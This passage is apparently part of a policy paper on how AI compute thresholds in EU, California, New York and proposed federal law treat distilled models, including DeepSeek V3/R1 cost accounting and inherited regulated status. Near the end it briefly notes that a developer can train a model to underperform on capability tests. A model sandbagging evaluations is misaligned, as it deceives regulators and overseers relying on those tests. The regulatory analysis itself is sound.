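The remaining principle is to revise thresholds and standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months, as methods change.

### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek released a month before R1. They point out that DeepSeek produced V3 partly by distilling R1, but that V3's widely quoted budget of about $6 million leaves out the compute used to train R1. They conclude that the project looked far cheaper than it was.

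The two models are harder to separate than this suggests. DeepSeek first pre-trained a base model, V3-Base. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it then produced V3 by fine-tuning that base partly on reasoning data derived from an "internal DeepSeek-R1 model". *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the reasoning model, reports that R1 also started from V3-Base. DeepSeek used the finished V3 to clean up R1's early training examples, judge some of its answers and supply part of its fine-tuning data.

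An accountant who adds the full cost of every parent model runs into a loop: V3's total includes R1's, which includes V3's. The way out is to list training runs instead of model names. A run can only use outputs that already exist, so runs cannot form a loop. Since DeepSeek needed the finished V3 to make the finished R1, V3's teacher must have been an earlier model in the R1 series. The total for a model m is then

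C(m) = Σ c(r), summed over every distinct run r upstream of m, including its own,

where c(r) is the compute of a run. Each run appears once, however many routes lead from it to the final model. This also fits Casper and colleagues' wording, since a developer only expends the compute for a base model once.

DeepSeek has published these figures, in hours of use of one H800 chip:

| Run | GPU-hours |
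|---|---|
| V3-Base, including the extension to longer inputs | 2,783,000 |
| Further training that turned V3-Base into V3 | 5,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 |

Suppose V3's teacher took as many GPU hours as all the R1 work together, which is 147,000 on top of the base model. Adding V3's 2,788,000 hours to R1's 2,930,000 gives 5,718,000, but this counts the 2,783,000 hours spent on the shared base model twice. Counting them once gives 2,935,000 hours, or about $5.9 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

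The omission that Casper and colleagues object to therefore amounts to about 5% of V3's published cost. They were writing before DeepSeek disclosed what R1's own training had cost. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that the $294,000 figure first appeared in September 2025, in material accompanying the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. Epoch AI had earlier guessed about $1 million, which would still have been less than a fifth of V3's budget.

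In FLOP, the omission is smaller still. Epoch AI estimated R1-Zero's reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its own answers are right, at 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of the 3 × 10^24 used to pre-train V3-Base. That estimate assumed 65,536 answers per training step, but *DeepSeek-R1* later reported 512, over 10,400 steps. With Epoch AI's other assumptions, including an average answer of 4,000 tokens, the estimate drops to about 6 × 10^21, or 0.2% of pre-training. Longer answers could raise it several times over, but only to around 1%. R1-Zero's share of chip time was much larger, probably because chips do far less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning. The same teacher could therefore count for quite different amounts under a cost trigger and a compute trigger.

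The loophole is still real. V3 and its teacher apparently shared a base model, so counting the teacher adds little compute. But the invented company's teacher had its own pre-training run, and leaving that out removes 90% of the total. A narrow count leaves out a lot of compute mainly when the teacher had a large pre-training run that isn't already included in the student's total.

The $294,000 figure is a better example of narrow accounting than the $6 million one. CTV News reported it as DeepSeek's cost of training R1, much less than the figures for American rivals. It leaves out V3-Base, which cost about nineteen times as much. The European Commission's rules already cover that case, because R1 started from V3-Base's weights.

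V3's published cost may have larger gaps elsewhere. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* excludes from that cost earlier research and ablation experiments, which test the effect of changing one part of a design. DeepSeek also trained expert models in areas such as mathematics and code to generate V3's final fine-tuning data, and the report gives no separate cost for them or for the internal R1 model.

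### One teacher with several students

DeepSeek used the data it had made for R1 to train six smaller models, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues do not discuss how to divide a teacher's compute in such a case. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of how to predict a student's performance from the compute behind it, offers a useful way to set out the options. It gives the teacher's running and training costs each a weight between 0 and 1, so that

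total = student compute + a × generation compute + b × teacher compute.

For the student in the example, the four extreme choices give these totals:

| Weights | When the study would use them | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | Other uses have already paid for the teacher and its logits | 3 × 10^23 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | The teacher already exists | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | The developer trains a teacher and stores its logits for reuse | 1.23 × 10^25 |
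| a = 1, b = 1 | The developer trains a teacher for a single student | 1.33 × 10^25 |

Weights between 0 and 1 make sense for a company deciding whether distillation is worth the money. If a teacher serves ten students, the company can reasonably assign a tenth of the teacher's cost to each. But these weights work badly in a legal threshold. With two students and b = 1/2, the total for the student in the example falls to 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's 10^25 threshold. The company could get this reduction by training a tiny second student it never intended to use. If it did so after releasing the first student, the first student's total would fall even though the model had not changed.

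Counting the teacher's full training compute toward every student avoids this, and it seems closer to the purpose of the threshold, since a student is no less capable because its teacher also taught others. The students' totals would add up to more compute than the company used, but that only matters if a regulator sums them.

The drawback of this choice is that it barely distinguishes between students. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model would have as much teacher compute added to its total as the 70-billion-parameter one. That is easier to accept if the threshold only triggers an examination. Casper and colleagues mention that policymakers could instead regulate developers or whole families of models, which would avoid having to divide the teacher's compute, but they leave the details to others.

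### A teacher that is still in training

Developers sometimes distill from a teacher before its training is finished. DeepSeek took about 600,000 reasoning samples from a version of R1 that had completed only its first round of reinforcement learning. It trained V3-Base on these and about 200,000 other samples, then ran another round of reinforcement learning to produce the final R1. It trained the six smaller models on the same set of about 800,000 samples.

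The teacher's second round of training therefore came after it had produced the student's training data, and cannot have improved that data. An upstream count should include only the teacher's compute up to the last output the student used. This works even when the teacher and student train at the same time, provided the developer records when it made each batch of data.

The published figures are not detailed enough to apply this to DeepSeek exactly, because the 41,000 hours for R1 cover both rounds. The six students' share of the R1 work must be between 106,000 and 147,000 hours, in addition to the base. A report that listed training stages separately could settle the matter. The difference would rarely be important for a teacher with a long pre-training run and a short final stage.

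### Where research ends

Deciding where a model's development begins is much harder. If a company invents a training method in one project and uses it in the next five, the experiments behind that method are in some sense upstream of all five models. Casper and colleagues accept that the boundary will stay ambiguous and rely on itemised reports to show where each company has drawn it.

The choice can greatly change the total. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three AI companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs behind their released models. It counts a shared base model only once, which avoids the double counting that arises with V3 and R1.

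| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies, disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the companies' final training costs, with wide margins of error. One family of video models accounts for much of MiniMax's higher share, which drops to about 12% without it.

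The rest of the money went on experiments, synthetic data, models that the companies never released and other research. Synthetic data and unreleased teachers clearly belong in a developer-wide count, but basic research may not. OpenAI's own accounts would not settle which spending to include. Epoch AI worked from press reports that separated the company's "training" compute from its "research" compute, but merged the two because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it tells them apart.

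Suppose the invented company releases both of its models, and their 1.33 × 10^25 FLOP makes up the same share of its research compute as released models do at these companies. Counting everything would give 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP at MiniMax's share and 1.4 × 10^26 at OpenAI's. Only the second total would put the student over the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. But Denain and Wu measured dollars, and they warn that experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. If a dollar of other research buys half as many operations as a dollar of final training, the totals fall to 3.6 × 10^25 and 7.6 × 10^25, both below the threshold.

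These figures are upper limits, since not everything a company tries contributes to one model. Even so, if a rule counts everything upstream without defining where research stops, estimates of the same model's compute could differ several-fold. That is far more than the 5% difference between V3 and R1, and it approaches the tenfold difference that the teacher makes in the example.

One workable rule would count a run if its weights, data or scores went into the final system, or if the developer ran it as a candidate for that system. Teachers, DeepSeek's expert models and discarded branches would all count. Small experiments would not count if their only result was what the staff learned, and the Commission treats research the same way. A company could still describe a large trial run as research, so an auditor would need to see what the company did with the results.

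The practical advantage of the widest boundary is that outsiders can measure it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that a customer's total use of a cloud provider's computers is an upper limit on any single job it ran there. OpenAI rented essentially all of its computing power in 2024, and MiniMax rents all that it uses for research. For companies like these, a regulator could add up the totals from every provider over the relevant period. If that sum plus any compute bought through APIs fell below the threshold, the company would not have to argue about teachers, shares or research. Only companies above it would need an itemised report. The method fails for a developer that owns its chips, unless the regulator can inspect the developer's records.

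## The case for regulating a student because its teacher is regulated

A developer-wide compute count needs a boundary between research and development, and for a large company, where it is drawn can change the total several-fold. Inherited status doesn't require a compute total for the teacher. The regulator asks whether the developer trained the student on another model's outputs, and whether that model is regulated. If both are true, the student's developer has the same duties as the teacher's developer.

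The EU regulates models above 10^25 FLOP because they can probably do what the most advanced models do, and some of those things are dangerous. If a student can do them too, the reason for regulating its teacher also applies to the student. It may even apply more strongly, because a small model is cheaper to run and easier to copy. The student may also lack the teacher's safeguards. A developer who trains it only on solved problems has little reason to expect it to learn the teacher's refusals.

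Unlike a developer-wide count, inherited status also treats identical students of one teacher alike, whether or not their developers own the teacher.

Inheriting the teacher's regulated status also requires less information than adding up compute, which depends on a figure the teacher's owner may keep secret. It is enough to know whether the teacher is above the threshold, and a regulator could publish a list of such models without revealing how much compute each one used. The two rules usually give the same result, since a student's total must exceed the threshold if its teacher's compute already does. They differ only when the teacher is below the threshold but teacher and student together are above it.

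The drawback is that a small difference in the teacher's compute can decide whether a student is regulated. The full set of EU duties applies to a weak student of a teacher trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while none apply to a much stronger student of a teacher trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher's status is also only a rough guide to what the student can do, because how much ability passes to the student varies with the method and the task.

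### Two ways to write the rule

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) treats distillation as a way around the thresholds and proposes two remedies. The first is simple inherited status, under which the duties apply to a student whenever its teacher is above the threshold.

The second lowers the threshold for any model whose developer used distillation, by the same factor that distillation reduces the compute needed. Pistillo and Villalobos put that factor at up to about ten. With a tenfold reduction, a 10^26 threshold like those in the state laws would become 10^25 for distilled models, and the EU's 10^25 would become 10^24.

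The invented company's teacher, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is over the EU threshold, so the first remedy covers its student in the EU. The second covers the student only if the compute for running the teacher counts, which the proposal leaves open. The student's own 3 × 10^23 FLOP is below the lowered threshold of 10^24, but including that compute raises the total to 1.3 × 10^24, above the threshold.

The remedies also cover different models. Pistillo and Villalobos worry about a developer whose best model is just below the threshold. Instead of training a larger model that would cross it, the developer could use the existing one as a teacher and get similar abilities with less compute. Inherited status would not cover this student, because its teacher was never regulated, but a lower threshold could.

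A lower threshold would also cover a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP that learned a little from a weak teacher, because the rule doesn't depend on the teacher. Since leading developers now distil routinely, the special threshold for distilled models could apply to almost everyone, unless the rule defined how much distillation triggers it.

### Where the factor of ten comes from

To set a lower threshold, a regulator needs to know how much more compute a developer would have used to reach the same ability without a teacher. Much of the evidence that Pistillo and Villalobos cite does not measure this.

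| Evidence | Reported saving | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| MiniLLM, experiments on language models | 60% less compute | Distilled and undistilled models with equal performance |
| DistilBERT | 40% fewer parameters | Student and teacher |
| TinyBERT | 7.5 times smaller | Student and teacher |
| Orca, taught by ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 10 times less compute | Student and ChatGPT |
| MiniMA, taught by Llama 2 7B | 50 times less compute | Student and teacher |
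| "Kickstarted" agents | 9.58 times fewer training steps | Taught agents and agents trained from scratch |
| "Reincarnated" agents | 10 to 15 times less compute to match an earlier agent, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it | New agents and earlier agents |

The agents in the last two rows learn by reinforcement learning, so their results may not carry over to language models. Comparing a student with its teacher doesn't show how much compute distillation saves either, because the student is usually weaker. Part of the apparent saving comes from accepting a less capable model, which any developer can do without a teacher.

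Pistillo and Villalobos assume that a model ten times smaller takes about ten times less compute to train. By the 6 × P × D formula, that is true if the student trains on as many tokens as its teacher. But they also describe scaling tokens with parameters as common practice, and in that case a model ten times smaller takes a hundred times less compute.

The MiniLLM comparison is the closest to what a regulator needs, and its 60% saving is a factor of 2.5. Dividing the thresholds by 2.5 instead of ten would set them at 4 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP for distilled models. The hypothetical student would then be below the EU threshold whether or not generation compute is counted.

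Pistillo and Villalobos qualify their figure with "up to" and acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings. Ten is defensible as a cautious figure for deciding when to examine a model, but much less so for deciding the model's status.

### A teacher that never reaches the market

The third way around the thresholds in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* is an "incognito" teacher. A developer trains a model above the threshold, never sells it, and uses it to teach a smaller model that it does sell. Pistillo and Villalobos note that whether this works depends on how thoroughly regulators verify compute and whether they look for models that stay inside the company. Their first remedy would cover the student whether or not the teacher was released.

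Developers may have ordinary reasons to release only the student, since a very large model can be too expensive to offer to customers and still be a good teacher. The regulatory effect is the same whatever the motive. The public gets a model that counts as small, and the large model behind it doesn't get the attention that a public release would bring.

California's law closes part of this gap. AGORA's archived copy of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or begun to. The definition doesn't require release, so an unreleased teacher above 10^26 FLOP would fall under the law. A large frontier developer must explain publicly how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, and must send the state summaries of its assessments of that risk, normally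 every three months.

The law requires a transparency report, with a summary of the risk assessments, when a developer releases a frontier model. A student far below 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, so its release would not require a report. The state could therefore have several summaries of the risks of a teacher used only inside the company, but none for the student sold to the public.

### New York's distillation clause

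New York went further and briefly had a law under which a distilled model could inherit its teacher's regulated status. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, passed the legislature in June 2025 with two definitions of a frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model produced by applying "knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million.

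The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Nearly every part of that definition would have been open to dispute.

The clause applied only if the teacher was larger than the student, so a company could have trained a student at least as large as its teacher and stayed outside it. DeepSeek's V3 learned from an early R1 model that apparently started from the same base and so was the same size. The clause would not have covered a pair like that, however much compute it used. The act also didn't say how to measure size. The invented teacher has 400 billion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for each token. A student with 150 billion parameters, all active, is smaller than that teacher by total parameters but larger by active parameters.

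The word "supervised" clearly covers logit matching and fine-tuning on a teacher's text. It less clearly covers training in which a teacher grades the student's own attempts, as in some forms of on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning.

The phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" made the clause depend partly on what the student could do. A student that scores a few points below its teacher probably has similar capabilities. But a small model that matches its teacher only in chemistry does not have similar capabilities overall, and it may be the model a regulator most wants to know about. The developer also couldn't be sure whether the clause applied until it had trained and tested the student.

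The clause did not cover students of students, because the teacher had to qualify under the first definition, by its own compute. A company could have distilled its frontier model into a mid-sized model and then distilled that model into a small one. The act would not have covered the small model unless a court treated it as a student of the frontier model.

### Who the cost floor spared

The $5 million floor worked as a second compute threshold. At DeepSeek's published cost for V3, about $5.6 million for some 3 × 10^24 FLOP, $5 million buys roughly 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At the rate implied by the act's pairing of 10^26 operations with $100 million, it buys 5 × 10^24. The clause therefore combined a link to a regulated teacher with a threshold between a twentieth and a fortieth of the ordinary one, lower than the tenth that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed.

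Even so, it would have exempted many students. At those prices, training the invented student costs $300,000 to $600,000. Fine-tuning a 10-billion-parameter base model on a million reasoning traces costs about $1,000. The act counted only the compute for a model's "final training run", so it probably left out what the developer paid for the traces and what someone else had spent on the base model. A fixed dollar amount also buys more operations as computing gets cheaper, so the floor would have risen in FLOP without an amendment.

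The New York State Senate's text also limited its duties to large developers, which it defined as companies that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. If a company had spent only $10 million, all of it on training a student of another company's frontier model, the student would have counted as a frontier model under the distillation clause, but the company would have had no duties.

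In practice, the clause mainly reached companies that taught students from their own frontier models. Any such company had already passed the $100 million mark, because the teacher alone had to cost more than that to qualify. The clause is therefore much closer to a developer-wide count than it first appears. It suits cases where the teacher is unreleased, and it spared outsiders from having to find out a rival's training compute. But it gave up equal treatment, which is one of the better arguments for inherited status, because if two companies had identical students, usually only the one that owned the teacher would have had duties.

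### What New York enacted in the end

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's law. The compromise replaced much of the bill's text. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

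Published summaries differ on whether the amendment kept the distillation clause. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) includes the clause, which was correct for the text signed in December. An article in the National Law Review describes the law as it would be amended and still includes distilled models. IRMI, which publishes guidance on risk and insurance, gives a definition based on compute alone for the law that takes effect in 2027.

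The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the 2025 article in full and replaced it with one that has no distillation clause. The new article defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model (a "foundation model") that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The *National Law Review* article describes the amendment as still to come, so it probably combined the new revenue test for large developers with the old definition of a model.

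The clause was nominally in force for about a week. The 2025 act was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after it became law, and the amendment that postponed and replaced it came eight days later. Hochul didn't mention distillation in her quoted objection. The clause seems to have disappeared because New York adopted California's definition, which never had such a clause.

New York's regulator probably can't restore it. The amended act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services make rules to implement the law. But the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a regulatory definition can generally clarify a statutory one, not override it, and a model trained with 10^24 operations is plainly below the 10^26 threshold. The office may also consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, and could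 perhaps use that power to ask large developers which of their smaller models learned from a frontier model. The state would then know which models to examine, though the students would still have no legal status of their own.

### What California counts

New York adopted the definition in SB 53, which AGORA reproduces. Under that definition, the 10^26 figure includes compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. The definition does not mention teachers or the compute used to run them.

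Like the European Commission's guidelines, this favours distillation over pruning. If a company prunes its own frontier model, the original training run seems to count, because the company has modified an earlier model. A student that starts from random weights doesn't modify an earlier model, so only its own training run counts.

The law also limits its reach over models that other people derive from a frontier model. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a downloaded frontier model has not done that, even though more than 10^26 operations went into the resulting model.

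California's legislature found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definition of a frontier model. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can check. Inherited status would be easier to predict than to check, since a developer knows which teacher it plans to use but distillation can be hard to prove from outside.

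California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further with derivatives. It would have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. A separate category of "covered model derivatives" included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies with less fine-tuning than that, copies with other changes after training, and copies combined with other software.

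Pistillo and Villalobos think this category could have included distillation. That seems doubtful for a student trained from scratch, because every kind of derivative on the list is a copy of the covered model, and such a student contains none of its teacher's weights. An earlier draft of SB 1047 covered models trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect them to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. If distillation lowers the compute needed to reach that level, a student could have qualified with far fewer operations. The final bill replaced this test with fixed numbers.

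### The federal bills of 2026

Congress is considering three main proposals for frontier AI, and the one with the clearest definition follows California's SB 53. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counted the original run and later modifications in almost the same words as SB 53, and its definition did not include teacher models.

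That version would also have prevented regulators from adopting the second remedy that Pistillo and Villalobos propose, because the official in charge could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If distillation made models trained with 10^25 operations as capable as today's frontier models, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, so the final definition may differ.

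The question matters more under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as a licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. If the student's own compute determined whether it needed a licence, a company could release the student while waiting for approval of the teacher. Whether this is possible depends on how the act defines an advanced model.

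The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, and its sponsors are asking for comments. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes plans for safety frameworks, incident reports and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but does not mention compute thresholds or distillation. A distillation clause would be easier to add to this draft than to a law already in force.

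### Thousands of descendants

The main objection to inherited status is that it spreads. If 20 regulated models each teach ten students, there are 200 more regulated models. If each student also teaches ten models and passes on its status, the next generation has 2,000, and the one after that has 20,000. Most would be small, many would be harmless, and some would come from individual developers who had never heard of the rule.

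These numbers are invented, but developers do modify popular models on this scale. In December 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. That figure isn't a count of distilled students, since most fine-tuning needs no teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos use it to argue that regulators cannot track every small fine-tuning run, and the same argument applies to small distillation runs.

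Pistillo and Villalobos nevertheless expect their remedies to be manageable, because fewer than 20 organisations had then trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. Those counts supported the lower threshold two years ago, though they may no longer do so. They are little evidence that inherited status would be manageable, because it would apply to everyone who distils those organisations' models. Pistillo and Villalobos concede in a footnote that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers using it to grow significantly. It also doesn't require a large team, since six people built Orca.

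Model-written text in web data would also spread regulated status to developers who didn't know they were training on it. If any one of the 17 models used to create Ultrafeedback were regulated, everyone who trained on that dataset could inherit duties from it.

### Ways to limit inheritance

A legislature could stop the spread with a cost floor, a limit to one generation, a minimum share of training data, or a requirement that the student be about as capable as its teacher. New York's clause used all of these except the data share. For students of a regulated teacher, the first three would work out as follows, if a law used only one of them:

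| Student | $5 million floor | One generation only | Teacher supplies 10% of training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented student, taught by logit matching | Spared | Covered | Covered if soft labels count |
| A 10-billion-parameter base model fine-tuned on a million traces | Spared | Covered | Spared |
| A small, cheap student of the invented student | Spared | Spared | Covered if the invented student is covered and supplies the 10% |
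| A $20 million model with stray teacher text in its web data | Covered | Covered | Spared |

The cost floor is the easiest to apply, because a developer knows what it spent. It protects hobbyists and small teams by exempting students that are cheap to train, but low cost is the reason developers distill models. It also doesn't address stray text in an expensive model's training data.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that ordinary fine-tuning should count only if it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. They derive this threshold from a scaling law in which the model's prediction error is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. Reducing the error by 2%, which they treat as the smallest reliable improvement, then takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or about 14% more. The threshold works badly for distillation because training the base model in the table on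 a million traces takes only 0.2% of its original compute. The scaling law also describes gains from additional ordinary training, which may be quite different from gains from a strong teacher's worked answers. Their fine-tuning rule would exempt this student, although their first remedy for distillation would regulate it.

Limiting inheritance to one generation reduces the number of regulated models and means that nobody has to trace a long ancestry. However, a company could evade the rule by training a middle-sized model from the regulated teacher and then using it to train the final student. A better rule might apply across any number of generations within one company and its formal partners, but only one generation between unrelated companies. A company has records of its own models but often can't find out which models were used to train another company's model.

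A minimum share of training data would deal with stray text and datasets like Ultrafeedback, although regulated status could still pass down a chain of students if each took enough of its data from the one before. The share is hard to define. The million reasoning traces contain 10 billion tokens, which is 0.2% of the total training data of the base model in the table but all of its fine-tuning data. In logit matching, the teacher supplies the target for every token, even if humans wrote all the text. A workable rule would count the tokens for which the teacher supplied either the text or the target, and apply the minimum separately to each stage of training. A developer could still fall below the minimum by mixing a teacher's traces with other data, but this might also weaken what the student learns.

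Limiting inherited status to students with abilities similar to their teacher's fits its purpose most closely. But if the regulator has to prove the similarity, it must test the student first, and could then regulate based on the result. The link to the teacher is more useful if it creates a presumption that the developer can rebut, as providers already can under Article 52 of the AI Act. The regulator could then use the teacher's status to decide which small models deserve attention, and the teacher's evaluations to decide what to look for in them. A developer could clear a harmless student by showing that it fails the tests that caused concern about its teacher. For a team as small as Orca's, that might be affordable if the teacher's developer shared the tests, but quite expensive if the team had to build its own.

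## The case for relying on capability tests or company size instead

Regulators could use capability tests to identify strong distilled models directly, rather than only to exempt models covered by a compute rule. They would then not need to decide how much of a teacher's compute to count towards its student. People who favour this approach doubt that any rule for attributing that compute will track ability well. They would regulate a model based on its capabilities or the size of the company that made it.

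### Why the total may mean little

Adding up compute only makes sense if a FLOP improves a model by about the same amount wherever a developer spends it. Epoch AI and its co-writers from Google DeepMind argue that the improvement varies. They believe OpenAI made o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training in reasoning, with less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. The same compute spent on more pre-training would have raised these scores very little.

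OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 came from GPT-4o, and o1 uses more compute to answer each question, so the comparison is rough. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning. By the revised estimate given earlier, that training took at most about 1% of the base model's pre-training compute.

Suppose the invented company has another 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to spend on its teacher. More pre-training would hardly improve the teacher, but reasoning training might greatly improve its traces and any student that learns from them. Under a developer-wide count, the student's total would be 1.45 × 10^25 FLOP in either case.

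A regulator could give reasoning training a higher weight, but the right weight would depend on the rest of the training process. Reasoning training works better with a strong base model, and its results also depend on the reward model that grades the answers. Distillation varies too, since a student can have several teachers or learn from a chain of ever smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks nobody understands well how much each kind of compute contributes, let alone how the kinds interact. Updating the threshold from time to time would be enough if better pre-training algorithms were the only change.

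Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, raise a harder case, in which a developer uses a regulated model to discover a more efficient architecture and then trains a new model with it, below the threshold. The new model isn't distilled from the old one, but the old one is partly responsible for what it can do. If a teacher's compute counts because the teacher contributed, it is difficult to explain why the old model's compute shouldn't count here too. A rule could count only models whose weights, data or scores went into the new one. That limit is workable, but it has little to do with the new model's ability.

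These arguments don't favour leaving the teacher out. A student-only count also adds pre-training and reasoning training together as if they were interchangeable.

### Scores that are too high for the declared compute

Erben and colleagues propose a way to catch under-reported compute. Because compute helps to predict benchmark scores, a regulator can use a model's scores to estimate how much compute a typical model would have needed to reach them, without any confidential information. They suggest using this estimate for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below the threshold, which is where most distilled students are.

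The regulator should combine many benchmarks, because compute predicts overall performance much better than performance on a single task. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, which took about 2% more compute. A regulator using that test alone could flag a model that is ordinary at everything else.

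Suppose the invented student scores as well as a typical model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. How suspicious this looks depends on which compute the company declares:

| Count | Declared FLOP | Estimated compute divided by declared compute |
|---|---|---|
| Student-only | 3 × 10^23 | 20 |
| Generation-inclusive | 1.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Developer-wide | 1.33 × 10^25 | 0.45 |

When a company estimates the same model's compute in two ways, Erben and colleagues treat a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. If we apply the same tolerance here, the student stands out only under the student-only count. It falls within the tolerance under the generation-inclusive count, which is close to the EU's, and looks like a large model with disappointing performance under the developer-wide count.

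The reference curve also goes out of date. If better algorithms are worth a doubling of compute every nine months, a new model trained without distillation would match what an 18-month-old curve predicts for a model with four times its compute. And because leading developers distil routinely, a newly fitted curve would partly describe distilled models, so an ordinary distilled model might not stand out.

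The check is better suited to catching false declarations than dangerous students, because a tiny model can perform unusually well for its size and still be harmless. To find dangerous students, a regulator could ignore their compute and compare their scores directly with those of regulated models.

### Designating a student below the threshold

The European Commission can designate models below 10^25 FLOP, so it could designate a student that turns out to be strong enough. Erben and colleagues cite this power in response to the objection that small models increasingly outperform large ones. They see no need to lower the threshold for everyone, because the Commission can designate small models individually.

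Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, a law firm's copy of the relevant annex, lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including a model's parameters, the size or quality of its training data, its compute, its capabilities and its reach. According to the European Commission, autonomy or tool use can be decisive for models that underlie AI agents. The annex doesn't mention teacher models, but a million reasoning traces from a leading model could reasonably count as high-quality data.

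The AI Office has the powers it needs to investigate. Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that since August 2026 the office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office could ask a student's developer which models produced its training data, and then test the student. The scientific panel can also alert the office to a student, though the implementing rules on EUR-Lex require at least a simple majority.

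The legal standard is a bigger obstacle. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider bears the burden of proof, but for a student below the threshold, the Commission has to justify designation. The Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. As artificialintelligenceact.eu points out, this is why the EU's code of practice for such models assumes that only about 5 to 15 providers will have systemic-risk duties. The hypothetical teacher, at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, is covered even though it may be some way behind the best models. Its student, a few points weaker, could be hard to designate unless it reached a very large number of users.

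Capability tests also have weaknesses. Nobody can run them before the model exists. Erben and colleagues warn that scores vary with the wording of prompts, that a model can fail a task it is capable of if testers don't draw out the ability, and that a developer can train a model to underperform. The version a regulator tests may not be the version the company deploys. General benchmarks would also miss a student model that learned only its teacher's chemistry skills. And if the developer has already published the student's weights, designation gives the developer new duties but doesn't recall existing copies.

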